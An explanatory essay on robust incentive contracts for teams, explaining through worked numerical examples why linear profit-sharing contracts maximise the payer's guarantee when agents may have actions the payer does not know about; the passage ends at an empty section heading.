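# Robust incentive contracts for teams when the payer does not know what the agents can do together

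## The problem of paying a team whose options are unknown

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how one party can use payments to get others to act in its interest. The principal designs the contract, promises payments that depend on results, and keeps whatever value is left. The agents do the work, choosing actions that cost them something and that the principal does not see. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* lists applications including employment, the regulation of monopolies, bank lending and corporate governance. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adds online labour markets and the payment of AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks on their own.

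Most of the theory assumes that the principal knows everything the agents can do. In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) dropped that assumption for a principal who pays a team. They proved that the principal gets the highest guaranteed profit from a linear contract, which pays each agent a fixed share of the value the team produces. Their work builds on Bengt Holmstrom's 1982 result that team members who divide all of their output among themselves have too little reason to work, and on Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result that a fixed share is the safest way to pay a single agent whose options are partly unknown.

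### Hidden action and limited liability

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper for that year's economics prize, illustrates the basic difficulty with a company's main shareholder and its manager. The shareholder sees the share price but not exactly how the manager runs the firm, and the manager may prefer actions that raise the manager's own payoff but lower the total. Economists call the manager's choice a hidden action and the resulting conflict of interest moral hazard. Results are poor evidence of effort because, in Carroll's example, a consultant may find a good solution by luck, or work hard and fail because the problem was difficult.

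If the agent has enough money and does not mind risk, the principal can solve the incentive problem by selling the project to the agent for a fixed fee. The agent then keeps everything the project yields and bears the full cost of each action, so it picks the action with the highest surplus, the expected value produced minus the cost of producing it. But many agents could not afford the fee or absorb the loss after a bad result. Models express this through limited liability, the rule that a contract never pays an agent less than zero. Without fines, the principal can encourage good actions only by paying more after good results, which usually means paying the agent more than the effort cost.

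An example from Dütting and colleagues shows the best contract when the principal knows everything except which action the agent chooses. The agent has three possible actions, and the project yields a reward of 0, 1 or 7.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
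| High effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

The best contract pays 3 if the reward is 7 and nothing otherwise. High effort then earns the agent 2.5 in expectation, or 0.5 after costs. Moderate effort also nets 0.5, but by the usual convention an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so the agent chooses high effort. The principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, whereas paying the agent a fixed share of the reward leaves the principal at most 3. The bonus does better because it is paid only for the outcome that most clearly distinguishes high effort from moderate effort.

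The principal needs every number in the table to find that bonus. Dütting and colleagues point out that such optimal contracts are sensitive to small errors in the numbers and sometimes pay the agent less for a better result. Contracts in actual use tend to be much simpler, and very often just pay a percentage.

### Shares that add up to one

Paying several agents raises a second difficulty, even when the payer knows the technology, meaning everything the agents can do, what it costs them and what results it produces. Holmstrom (1982) studied this difficulty, the free-rider problem, in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Suppose two partners split their joint output equally, and each can add 40 to it through effort that costs them 30. If both work, they produce 80 at a cost of 60, a surplus of 20. But working adds only 20 to a partner's own pay, less than the 30 it costs, so neither works. A partner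 who free-rides saves all of their own effort, while the other bears half of the resulting loss.

No split of the output can keep both partners working under budget balance, the rule that payments to the agents add up to exactly the value produced. Pay can depend only on output, and output falls from 80 to 40 whichever partner shirks. To keep both working, each partner's pay must therefore fall by at least 30 when output falls to 40. The two reductions would total at least 60, but under budget balance they must total exactly 40.

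In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes that fill in gaps in Holmstrom's proof, Border (2004) extends the argument to any number of agents choosing any level of effort. Border proves that with more than one agent, no budget-balanced sharing rule makes the surplus-maximizing efforts a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. Suppose output falls short by a small amount ε. Any of the n agents could have caused this by slackening a little. At the surplus-maximizing efforts, the last unit of each agent's effort cost produces one unit of output, so the agent who slackened saved about ε. To deter everybody, each agent's pay must fall by about ε, so total pay must fall by about n times ε. Budget balance lets total pay fall by only ε, so both conditions can hold only if n is 1. The proof does not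 require a smooth sharing rule and allows negative payments, so jumps, thresholds and fines do not get around it.

An outsider can solve this problem. For example, a principal who does no work could pay each partner 35 if output reaches 80 and nothing otherwise. If both partners work, each nets 5 and the principal keeps 10. A partner who shirks while the other works nets 0. In general, the principal promises each agent a bonus somewhat above the cost of that agent's best effort, payable only if the team hits the target, and the bonuses total less than the target output. If the team falls short, the principal keeps whatever it produced, so the agents lose more than the missing output. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to exist. Unlike a partnership that distributes all its output, a firm that partly separates ownership from labour can use a scheme in which payments to the agents don't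 always add up to output.

Both halves of the result depend on agents being risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected amounts. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the outsider's scheme can fail when agents are risk-averse, and that a budget-balanced "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the agents after a low outcome, can sometimes lead them to choose the best efforts. The robust-contracting literature mostly assumes risk-neutral agents.

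More importantly, the target bonus relies on the principal knowing the technology. Suppose the first of the two partners also has a free trick that the principal doesn't know about. If the second partner works, the trick yields an output of 80 one time in five and nothing otherwise; if the second partner rests, it yields nothing. While the second partner works, the first earns 35/5 = 7 from the trick but nets only 5 from honest work, so the first uses the trick. Working then costs the second partner 30 and brings in 7, so the second partner rests. Output falls to zero, and the principal loses the profit of 10, because the original description, though correct in every number, omitted the trick.

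### One agent with unknown actions

A principal who does not know every action available to a team can judge a contract by its guarantee, which is the lowest expected profit it yields over all technologies that contain the known one. The known technology is the part of the technology that the principal is sure exists. With this approach, principals do not have to attach probabilities to actions they have not thought of, which is hard to do. A contract is max-min optimal if it has the highest guarantee among the contracts under consideration.

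Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, open with an example of such a guarantee. A contract pays an agent a quarter of output. The principal does not know everything the agent can do, but knows of one action that would give the agent an expected payoff of at least 1,500 after costs. The agent will choose a different action only if it is at least as good for the agent. Costs are never negative, so the agent's expected pay must also be at least 1,500. The principal keeps three times what the agent is paid, and therefore gets at least 4,500 in expectation, whatever other actions the agent has.

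The general formula takes two lines. Let the known action have expected output E and cost c, and let the agent's share be s. The known action leaves the agent sE − c, so the agent's expected pay is at least that much whatever the agent does. The principal receives (1 − s)/s for each unit the agent receives, which gives

guarantee = ((1 − s)/s) × (sE − c) = (1 − s)(E − c/s).

A larger share reduces the fraction the principal keeps but raises the payoff that any unknown action has to match. The expression multiplies out to E + c − sE − c/s, which is highest when the share s is √(c/E). This share gives a best guarantee of (√E − √c)², as long as E exceeds c.

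With E = 100 and c = 25, the best share is 0.5 and the guarantee is 25. This figure is exact. Under a half share, the known action leaves the agent 25, so the agent would prefer a free unknown action with an expected output just over 50, which would leave the principal with about 25. A principal who was certain that the known action was the only productive one would offer a share of 0.25, just enough to cover the cost, and keep 75. That share guarantees nothing if the agent has hidden options, because the agent gains nothing from the known action and would prefer a free action that produces almost nothing. The best guarantee therefore requires doubling the agent's share, and it is only a third of what the principal could keep with full knowledge.

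When the principal knows of several actions, she should base the contract on the one with the largest √E − √c, which need not be the one with the largest surplus. If a second action has an expected output of 64 and a cost of 4, its surplus is 60, compared with 75 for the action above, but it supports a larger guarantee, (8 − 2)² = 36, with a share of only 0.25. It is harder to secure a guarantee with a high-cost action because the agent needs a larger share before the payoff from that action is enough to deter him from choosing unknown actions with low output.

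Many contracts guarantee the payer something, but Carroll (2015) proved in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* that none guarantees more than the best linear contract. The bonus contract from the table of three actions illustrates the proof. It pays the agent 3 if the reward is 7 and nothing otherwise, so the agent is sure of a payoff of 0.5.

Carroll first finds the worst case, which is the distribution of rewards that leaves the principal with the least among all those that pay the agent at least 0.5 in expectation. Here, that distribution gives a reward of 7 with probability 1/6 and 0 otherwise, leaving the principal with 4/6, or about 0.67, on average. The same contract earns the principal 3.5 when the table is complete.

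The next step is to draw a straight line that lies on or above the contract at every reward and touches it at the worst case. In the example, the line is a share of 3/7 of the reward, which pays the same as the bonus at 0 and 7 and more at 1. A contract that follows this line never pays the agent less than the bonus did, so the agent's known payoff cannot fall, and here it rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. The principal still receives at least 4/3 of whatever the agent receives, as in the earlier worst case, so the guarantee cannot fall either, and here it rises to about 0.95. In general, the line may also include a constant payment, which the principal can drop without changing the agent's choice. The principal then only has to choose the best share, which for the three-action table is √(2/6), about 0.58, with a guarantee of about 1.07.

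The geometry works because the principal knows one thing for certain, a lower bound on the agent's payoff. The principal can turn this into a lower bound on profit only through a relation between the agent's pay and the principal's profit. A nonlinear contract also provides such a relation, but with slack at some outcomes, and the principal could have used that money to strengthen the agent's incentives.

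This result depends on several assumptions, including limited liability. Without limited liability, the principal in the example with E = 100 and c = 25 could sell the project to the agent for a fixed 75 and so secure the entire known surplus. Carroll also notes that the model does not suit cases where the agent might gain a lot privately from harmful actions, such as stealing all the output, because there may then be no contract that guarantees the principal anything.

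In Carroll's model, linear contracts remain optimal if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output. This addresses the objection that the model lets the agent produce large outputs at no cost. The result also holds if the agent has at most one action the principal doesn't know about, provided it could be any action. It may not hold if unknown actions must resemble known ones.

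One may also doubt that anybody chooses contracts by their worst case. Carroll offers a looser reading, in which people who cannot write down their problem exactly settle for a contract that does reasonably well across a range of rough models. For Walton and Carroll, the worst case can simply be a way to state how robust a contract is. Both readings seem easier to defend than the literal one, in which the principal ignores how likely the bad cases are. Under the literal reading, Carroll's analysis suggests that a principal could raise the guarantee by choosing among contracts at random, but Carroll left open how best to do so.

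### A team whose game only the agents know

*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) studies Holmstrom's team under Carroll's kind of uncertainty. The 2017 version is an open draft, and its theorem numbers and details may differ from the published article. There are I agents. Agent i chooses an action aᵢ from a finite set Aᵢ and bears a private cost cᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ 0, which may represent money or dislike of the task. Each action profile a = (a₁, …, a_I) determines a probability distribution F(a) over a finite set Y of possible outcomes. The action sets, costs and distributions make up the technology.

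An outcome y can be a sales total or a detailed record with separate measures of what each agent did. It has a monetary value v(y), and the value of the worst outcome is set at zero. The contract can depend on everything in the record. This generality matters for the result, because if the contract could depend only on a total, it would be unsurprising that pay depends on the total.

A contract w specifies a payment to each agent for every outcome, and limited liability means that no payment can be negative. If the outcome is y, agent i's payoff is wᵢ(y) − cᵢ(aᵢ), and the principal's payoff is v(y) minus the sum of the payments. Everyone is risk neutral.

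The agents know the technology, and each knows that the others know it. The principal knows only a subset of each agent's actions, the costs of those actions, and the outcome distribution of every action profile made up entirely of them. The true technology must be consistent with this knowledge, but it may also contain any finite number of further actions for any agent. Dai and Toikka assume that the principal can list every outcome that might occur, including outcomes that no known profile can produce, and knows what each is worth. This assumption is easy to accept for a sales team, but it is strong where a result can look good on delivery and turn out harmful later.

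The contract and the true technology define a game, and the agents play a Nash equilibrium of it, possibly one in which some of them randomize. If there are several equilibria, Dai and Toikka assume the agents play the one that is best for the principal. This assumption matters once agents can act together.

They describe two situations that the model fits. In one, the principal faces a single team and knows less than its members do, perhaps because the contract must be set before anyone knows the working conditions or even who will be on the team. In the other, one contract has to serve many teams in many circumstances. Their example is the cabin crews of a large airline, who deal with different aircraft, passengers, weather and faults on each flight. The crew can see the situation, but explaining and proving it to head office every time would cost too much.

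A principal who does not know what a single agent can do gains nothing by asking, as Carroll proved for menus of contracts from which the agent chooses. With several agents who all know the same facts, there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports truthfully and the principal's uncertainty disappears. Dai and Toikka consider this solution too easy because it relies on the agents settling on that particular equilibrium. They rule it out by letting the contract depend only on the outcome, and they leave the harder version of the question for later work.

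The model has two objectives, which correspond to Holmstrom's partnership and Holmstrom's firm.

- Under budget balance the agents divide the whole value among themselves, and the aim is the highest guaranteed surplus: expected value less all the agents' costs, in the worst technology that contains the known one.
- With an outside principal who keeps the remainder, the aim is the highest guaranteed profit: expected value less all payments, again in the worst such technology.

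A contract that pays nothing guarantees a profit of at least zero, so a contract is useful to the principal only if it guarantees more. Under budget balance, the surplus can be negative, but never by more than the sum of the agents' lowest known costs, because each agent can always take its lowest-cost known action.

Carroll's argument does not carry over directly to teams. Applying it would mean paying each agent a fixed share, working out what each is sure to get from the known actions, and converting that into a floor for the principal. But in a team, results depend on the profile of all the agents' actions, so no agent can be sure of a result from their own action alone. With ten agents and two known actions each, the principal knows the distributions of results for 1,024 profiles. One further action for one agent creates 512 new profiles with unknown distributions, even though the other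 nine agents are taking known actions in each.

An example with two agents shows the consequences. Each can work at a cost of 10 or rest at no cost. The second agent can also take a free shortcut that the principal does not know about. The table gives the expected value the agents produce.

| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 rests | Agent 2 takes the unknown shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 100 | 40 | 80 |
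| Agent 1 rests | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Value added by agent 1's work | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Suppose the contract pays each agent 40 percent of the value and leaves the principal 20 percent. In the known part of the table, both agents work, because each does better by working whatever the other does. The value is then 100, each agent nets 30, and the principal gets 20.

When the shortcut is available, agent 2 prefers it to working whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2 nets 32 instead of 30 if agent 1 works, and 24 instead of 6 if agent 1 rests. Agent 1 still has the same options at the same costs, but its work now adds only 20 to the value instead of 60. Its 40 percent share of that is 8, which is less than the cost of 10, so agent 1 rests. The team produces 60, each agent nets 24 and the principal gets 12.

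This could not have happened in the one-agent model, where a further option can only help the agent who has it, so the known payoff is a floor. If the floor of 30 had held for these two agents, each would have been paid at least 30, so the value would have been at least 75 and the principal's part at least 15. Instead, both agents end up below 30, including the one who gained the option, and the principal ends up below 15.

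## Why pay that sets agents against one another guarantees nothing

In that example each agent received 40 percent of the value, so any change in the result moved both agents' pay in the same direction. Many contracts instead reward one agent for outdoing another, as when a firm promotes the employee with the best figures. There is a good case for this if the principal knows the technology. In Holmstrom's theory the best contract uses every measure that carries information about an agent's action, which can include a colleague's results. Holmstrom showed that for some known technologies the best contract is a tournament, which pays a prize to the agent with the highest output. Dai and Toikka use a tournament to introduce their argument that competitive pay guarantees the principal nothing when the agents may have actions the principal does not know about.

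### A prize for the higher output

Suppose a principal measures the output of each of two agents and values the sum. The agent with the higher output wins a prize of 10, and they split it if they tie. As far as the principal knows, each agent can either work at a cost of 3 and produce 20, or rest for free and produce nothing. Working is better whatever the other agent does, because an agent who works nets 2 instead of 0 if the other works, and 7 instead of 5 if the other rests. Both agents therefore work and produce 40 in total, and the principal keeps 30 after paying the prize.

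Suppose each agent also has one costless action that the principal does not know about. An agent who uses it against any known action wins the prize at the other agent's expense, for example by claiming credit for the other's work. If both agents use their unknown actions, they produce nothing, so they tie and split the prize. The table shows each agent's pay minus cost, with agent 1's figure first.

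| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 rests | Agent 2 sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 2, 2 | 7, 0 | −3, 10 |
| Agent 1 rests | 0, 7 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| Agent 1 sabotages | 10, −3 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Sabotage is each agent's best choice whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to sabotage. The principal gets no output, still owes the prize, and loses 10.

The same thing happens with any other set of known actions. If both agents choose known actions, their pay adds up to 10, so at least one of them expects 5 or less and could get 10 by sabotaging. No equilibrium therefore consists only of known actions. If one agent might sabotage, the other strictly prefers to sabotage too, because doing so earns 5 instead of nothing if the first agent sabotages, and 10, the most anyone can earn, if the first agent does anything else. The first agent's best reply is then to sabotage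 for certain.

Economists worried about this long before the robust-contracting literature. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that personnel managers like to keep pay differences small because, when rewards depend on comparisons, a smaller gap reduces uncooperative behaviour. But according to Amegashie's review *Sabotage in Contests* (2013), a smaller gap also weakens the incentive to work, so output may rise or fall.

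Both effects appear in the example if sabotage costs 7. With a prize of 10, an agent whose rival works nets 3 from sabotage and only 2 from honest work, so it prefers sabotage. With a prize of 7, sabotage nets nothing and work nets 0.5, so both agents can settle on working, and the principal keeps 33. With a prize below 6, neither agent would work.

A smaller prize reduces the principal's worst-case loss but does not eliminate it. The principal cannot rule out that sabotage takes no effort, and in that case it is the only equilibrium for any positive prize, and the principal loses the whole prize. Adding contestants does not provide a guarantee either. Amegashie describes a result by Konrad (2000) that sabotage becomes less attractive in a large field because sabotaging one rival also helps all the others. This protects the principal only if the agents have no way to get ahead of everyone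 at once, and the principal does not know whether that is true.

### What it means for pay to align interests

A tournament is an extreme case, since one agent's gain in pay is always the other's loss. Drawing a contract as a graph helps show how much conflict it can contain before its guarantee disappears. Each possible outcome is a point, with agent 1's pay measured to the right and agent 2's pay measured upward. When the outcome is uncertain, the possible pairs of expected payments fill the smallest shape without dents that contains these points. For the tournament, this shape is a straight line falling from (0, 10) to (10, 0), with the tie in the middle at (5, 5). Moving along the line in either direction makes one agent better off and the other worse off.

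A contract has interest alignment if no two agents, judging by their pay, ever rank two outcome distributions in opposite ways. Dai and Toikka show that this is the same as requiring all the payment profiles to lie on one ray along which no agent's pay falls. In the drawing, two agents disagree whenever the shape contains two points with one above and to the left of the other. Every falling line contains such a pair, as does any shape with an area, however thin, so the shape must be a line that rises or is exactly level or vertical. On a level line, agent 2 earns the same whatever the outcome, so the agents do not disagree. With more than two agents, the condition has to hold for every pair.

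An aligned contract gives the team a score between zero and one, and each agent's pay rises from its lowest to its highest level in proportion to that score. The principal may use a detailed record of who did what to work out the score, but may not use it to favour one agent over another.

The definition of aligned pay covers more than fixed shares of the value. It also includes paying nothing, a flat wage, and the target bonus for Holmstrom's two partners, since both always earn the same. Yet under that bonus, one partner's hidden trick was enough to wipe out the principal's profit, so alignment alone is not enough for a good guarantee. Alignment also concerns only pay, so agents with aligned pay can still each prefer that somebody else do the work.

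Dai and Toikka's first theorem makes alignment a requirement. It has two parts, one for each objective.

- If a contract fails to align the agents' interests, its guaranteed profit is no higher than that of paying nothing.
- If the contract is also budget balanced, its guaranteed surplus is no higher than that of any budget-balanced contract that does align interests.

The second part applies to partnerships in which each partner keeps what they personally bill. This rule is budget balanced but not aligned, because moving a case from one partner to another makes the first poorer and the second richer. Any fixed division of the total guarantees at least as much surplus, even if the percentages are chosen at random.

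Walton and Carroll's *Supplement to "A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models"* (2022) summarizes the theorem as saying that a positive guarantee is possible only if every agent's incentives are an affine transformation of every other's, meaning a fixed multiple of them plus a fixed amount. In their own version of the team model, they start from this condition and pay all agents equally.

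### How small steps lead to the worst outcome

To prove the theorem, Dai and Toikka take an arbitrary misaligned contract and construct technologies in which it performs badly. Agents respond only to expected pay and cost, and every point in the drawing is the expected pay under some distribution of outcomes. The principal's knowledge doesn't limit what happens when someone uses an unknown action, so Dai and Toikka can assign any point to each profile that includes such an action. The bad equilibrium must be the only one, though, because the model assumes the agents play whichever equilibrium is best for the principal.

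This is easiest when no outcome is best for every agent, as in the tournament. Some contracts of this kind look far more reasonable than a tournament because they contain only a little competition and never pay the agents more than the team produces. Suppose two agents work on a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the record of a success names one of them as leader. The leader gets 30 and the other agent gets 10, while neither gets anything after a failure. Total pay is always 40 percent of the project's value, and both agents prefer success to failure.

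As far as the principal knows, each agent can work at a cost of 5 or rest for free. If both work, the project succeeds and each is equally likely to be the leader, so each nets 15 on average and the principal keeps 60. If only one works, the project succeeds half the time, and the worker is then the leader. If neither works, the project fails. Both agents therefore choose to work.

Now suppose each agent has three free actions the principal doesn't know about. An agent who uses the first against a known action makes the project succeed and becomes its leader. The table shows expected results for five combinations of the new actions. Every other combination that includes a new action yields nothing.

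| Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Agent 1's pay | Agent 2's pay | Value | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new | First new | 20 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Second new | First new | 21 | 7 | 70 | 42 |
| Second new | Second new | 3 | 9 | 30 | 18 |
| Third new | Second new | 4 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| Third new | Third new | 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

Known actions are never a best reply in this game. If the other agent plays a known action, an agent's first new action pays 30, while a known action nets at most 15. If the other agent plays their own first new action, the figures are 20 and at most 10. If the other agent plays a later new action, a known action nets at most zero, while some new action always pays a positive amount.

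With the known actions gone, the agents move down the table by switching actions in turn. Agent 1 switches from its first new action to its second and gets 21 instead of 20. That leaves agent 2 with 7, so it switches to its own second action and gets 9. This leaves agent 1 with 3, so it switches again and gets 4. Agent 2 is then left with 2, and it switches again and gets 3. The last row is the only equilibrium. Each switch gains the agent who makes it 1 or 2 and costs the other agent between 3 and 18. Together, the switches reduce the value from 100 to 10 and the principal's profit from 60 to 6.

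Giving each agent another action, in the same proportions as the last pair, would lower the value to about 3.3 and the profit to 2. More actions of this kind would keep reducing the profit toward zero, so the contract cannot guarantee any positive profit.

Saving effort plays no part in these switches, because all the new actions are free. That is why nothing limits the damage. With aligned pay, an agent never raises its own pay by lowering the value, so it will lower the value only to save on cost, and the cost it can save is limited. Under the leader's bonus, an agent can lower the value and earn more, and it can do so again after the other agent responds.

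Dai and Toikka note that the process takes more steps when competition is milder. With payments of 30 and 10, an agent who goes from follower to leader can accept a fall in the value to just over a third of its previous level. If the leader got 21 and the follower 19, the agent would accept a fall of only about a tenth. Bringing the value below 10 would then take 24 switches, compared with three at 30 and 10. Under the theorem, neither contract guarantees anything, but the second fails only if the agents have a much longer list of unknown actions, each of which lowers the value by just the right amount.

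### Paying each agent for its own output

The obvious way to avoid a contest is to pay each agent only for its own output. Amegashie reports Lazear's suggestion that bonuses for individual output may suit senior managers better than relative pay, because aggressive people tend to reach the top when promotion depends on winning.

But individual pay is not aligned either. Suppose each agent's measured output is either 0 or 50, and the contract pays each agent 40 percent of its own output. The possible payments to the two agents are then (0, 0), (20, 0), (0, 20) and (20, 20). Unlike the tournament, this contract has an outcome that is best for both agents, (20, 20), but they still disagree about whether (20, 0) is better than (0, 20).

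Suppose each agent knows how to produce an output of 50 for certain by working at a cost of 5. Both work, each nets 15, and the principal keeps 60. Now suppose each agent can also take the other's finished work and hand it in as its own, at no cost, and the principal does not know this is possible. If the other agent rests, there is nothing to take. If both try to take, each still has a one-in-twenty chance of an output of 50.

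| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 rests | Agent 2 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 15, 15 | 15, 0 | −5, 20 |
| Agent 1 rests | 0, 15 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 takes | 20, −5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither agent rests in equilibrium, because taking is better than resting if there is any chance that the other agent works or takes, and working is better than resting if the other is certain to rest. When neither rests, taking is also better than working. It yields 20 rather than 15 if the other agent works, and 1 rather than −5 if the other agent takes. So both take, they produce an expected value of 5, and the principal keeps 3. If the chance of one in twenty were smaller, the principal's profit would be closer to zero.

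Lazear was right that individual pay does not reward agents for harming a colleague in itself. An agent paid this way would spend nothing to reduce a colleague's output, but it would also give up nothing to protect that output, and here the harmful action saves the agent 5. A contract can therefore expose the principal to destructive behaviour merely by making the agents indifferent to one another's results.

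The general proof for contracts with a shared best outcome relies on the same cost saving. If reaching that outcome is costly for at least one agent, Dai and Toikka can add free actions that pay almost as much and that at least one agent prefers. The agents then move away from the best outcome, and a chain like the one for the leader's bonus leads them to the worst.

The construction fails if known actions reach the shared best outcome at no cost to any agent. If working were free in the last example, both agents would earn 20, the most the contract ever pays. No unknown action could give them more, so the principal would keep 60 whatever the technology. But paying nothing would guarantee the principal the full 100, because unpaid agents with free actions are indifferent, and the model assumes that indifferent agents do what the principal prefers. This is why the theorem compares misaligned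 contracts with paying nothing instead of stating that their guarantee is zero.

### When the guarantee is exactly nothing

The theorem has a stronger form when valuable work is costly to someone, as it is in most applications. Dai and Toikka require every known action profile to meet at least one of two conditions.

- Costly production means that if the profile produces any expected value, at least one agent bears a positive cost.
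- Full support means that the profile either produces the worst outcome for certain or gives every possible outcome some chance of occurring.

The costly production condition rules out valuable work that is free for everyone. The full support condition allows such work, but a free action profile that might lead to any outcome cannot guarantee all the agents their highest pay. Under either condition, for any misaligned contract there are technologies in which the chance of producing anything of value is as close to zero as one likes in every equilibrium. The principal's guaranteed profit is therefore at most zero, even if somebody else pays the agents, because the contract guarantees no valuable output. Under budget balance, the guaranteed surplus falls to its lowest possible level, at which the agents bear their lowest known costs and produce nothing.

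For budget-balanced contracts, the guarantee falls to this level under an even weaker condition, which is that no known action profile is both free for every agent and certain to produce the most valuable outcome. Most teams that need a contract meet this condition.

### How far-fetched the bad games are

These results depend on technologies that the principal may find implausible. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, attributes Dai and Toikka's result to games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent gains by doing something that lowers the other's productivity and both end up worse off. If a principal wants a robust contract but is sure that the agents cannot affect one another's work, these games are impossible, and Kambhampati finds that the best contract is no longer linear. The example in the table for individual pay also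 requires that one agent can take the other's output.

The objection is weaker for real teams, whose members share information and depend on one another's help. Dai and Toikka's own examples of harmful actions, withholding help and failing to pass a task to a better-equipped colleague, take little ingenuity. Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey *Sabotage in Contests* (2015) describes a review system at Microsoft that ranked employees against each other. An engineer there reported open sabotage between colleagues, and some employees quietly withheld information to keep others from getting ahead in the rankings.

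Sabotage is usually costly in contest models. The costs Chowdhury and Gürtler list are the effort it takes, the trouble of hiding it and the punishment if it is discovered. A principal who could be sure of such costs could safely use some competition, as the calculation with a sabotage cost of 7 showed. But keeping quiet, as in the previous example, takes no effort and is hard to detect, so when agents depend on one another for help, it seems risky to assume that every harmful action has a substantial minimum cost.

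The longer chains are harder to defend because they require a series of unknown actions with finely adjusted effects, and agents who follow the logic to the end even though both would have been better off stopping at the start. A principal who offers the 21 and 19 split probably has little to fear from them. Under the theorem, that contract still guarantees nothing, because the guarantee does not depend on how likely each technology is.

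Dai and Toikka acknowledge that the worst case over all games is a strong assumption, and they call the prediction that every team should have a linear contract "obviously empirically false". They suggest reading the theorem as identifying one force among several. The more a principal worries about unknown games, the stronger the reason to align the agents' pay, and a principal who can rule out more games has more freedom in choosing the contract's form. On this reading, competition could still be right for a particular firm, but the case for it has to rest on knowledge of what the agents can do to each other.

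When agents' pay rises together, they also have a reason to use unexpected opportunities to help one another and to hand tasks to whoever does them best. Dai and Toikka mention this benefit of alignment but cannot measure it, because they judge contracts only by their worst-case outcomes.

Competitive pay can also fail without hidden actions. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, studies agents who know the average result of each level of effort but not how results vary around that average, and who dislike not knowing what they will earn. Zuo proves that unless every team member's pay is affine in the measured results, meaning a fixed amount plus a fixed rate for each measure, the only equilibrium robust to this uncertainty is for no one to make any effort. Tournament pay is not affine because the prize jumps when one agent overtakes the other. A fixed rate for each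 agent's own output is affine, so the case against individual pay still depends on what agents may be able to do to one another's work.

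## Why fixed shares of the value survive

Alignment rules out contests and separate pay, but it still allows contracts under which the agents earn more when the principal earns less, such as paying a whole team by the hour for a job the principal wants finished quickly. Dai and Toikka therefore also had to prove that no aligned contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one. The proof takes a few lines of algebra for a partnership that divides its whole output, but it is longer for a principal who keeps the remainder, because total pay can then depend on the outcome in any way.

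### When the agents divide everything

Let λ(y) be the score, from zero to one, that sets every agent's pay under an aligned contract. Under budget balance, total pay equals the value v(y). The worst outcome, which is worth zero, therefore has the lowest score, and the most valuable outcome, y*, has the highest. At the worst outcome there is nothing to divide, and limited liability prevents the contract from taking money from one agent to pay another, so every agent gets zero. At any other outcome,

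wᵢ(y) = λ(y) × wᵢ(y*).

Adding this up over the agents gives v(y) = λ(y) × v(y*), so the score is v(y)/v(y*). Putting the score back into the first equation gives

wᵢ(y) = (wᵢ(y*)/v(y*)) × v(y).

The fraction in brackets does not depend on y. It is agent i's fixed share αᵢ, and the shares add up to one.

Suppose a senior and a junior partner agree to split the best outcome, worth 100, into 70 and 30. To agree about risk, they must then split an outcome worth 40 into 28 and 12. Suppose they split the 40 equally instead, perhaps to protect the junior partner. An even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 35 to the senior partner and 15 to the junior, so the senior partner prefers that gamble to a certain 20 and the junior partner does not. With hidden actions, this disagreement can hurt the payer just as a contest can.

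The algebra also implies that detailed records of who did what are useless for setting pay in a partnership, because each partner's pay must be the same for any two outcomes of equal value.

A nonlinear budget-balanced contract is therefore always misaligned, and for most teams a misaligned contract gives the lowest possible guarantee. If some division into fixed shares guarantees such a team more, every best contract is linear. Dai and Toikka see this as an argument for profit-sharing, or equity, in teams that have no outsider to supply or absorb money.

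### A floor for the whole team

With an outside principal, the first step is to subtract each agent's lowest payment from its pay at every outcome. This saves the principal money and leaves the agents' choices unchanged, because they lose the same amount whatever they do. In an aligned contract, all the agents receive their lowest pay at the same outcome, so what remains has a simple form:

wᵢ(y) = αᵢ × W(y).

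Here W(y) is the agents' total pay and αᵢ is agent i's share of that total. The shares add up to one, but total pay can depend on the outcome in any way.

As the example with the unknown shortcut showed, no agent in a team is sure of its known payoff, but the team as a whole has a floor on its total pay. To find it, suppose every agent's share is positive, and define for each action profile

P = expected total pay − the sum of every agent's cost divided by that agent's share.

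If only one agent changes its action, the other agents' costs stay the same. P then changes by the change in that agent's payoff divided by its share, so the agent gains if and only if P rises. Game theorists call a quantity with this property a potential. At the profile with the highest P, no agent can gain by changing its action alone, so this profile is an equilibrium.

Unknown actions only add profiles, so they cannot lower the highest P. Because costs are never negative, the agents' total pay is at least P. Every technology therefore has an equilibrium in which total pay is at least the highest P among the known profiles.

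In the example with the shortcut, each agent received 40 percent of the value, which is half of total pay. If both worked, total pay was 80 and each had a cost of 10, so P was 80 − 20 − 20 = 40. The shortcut reduced total pay to 48, still above this minimum. The principal receives a quarter of what the agents receive, so the contract guarantees the principal at least 10. With the shortcut, the principal got 12.

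### Replacing total pay by a straight line

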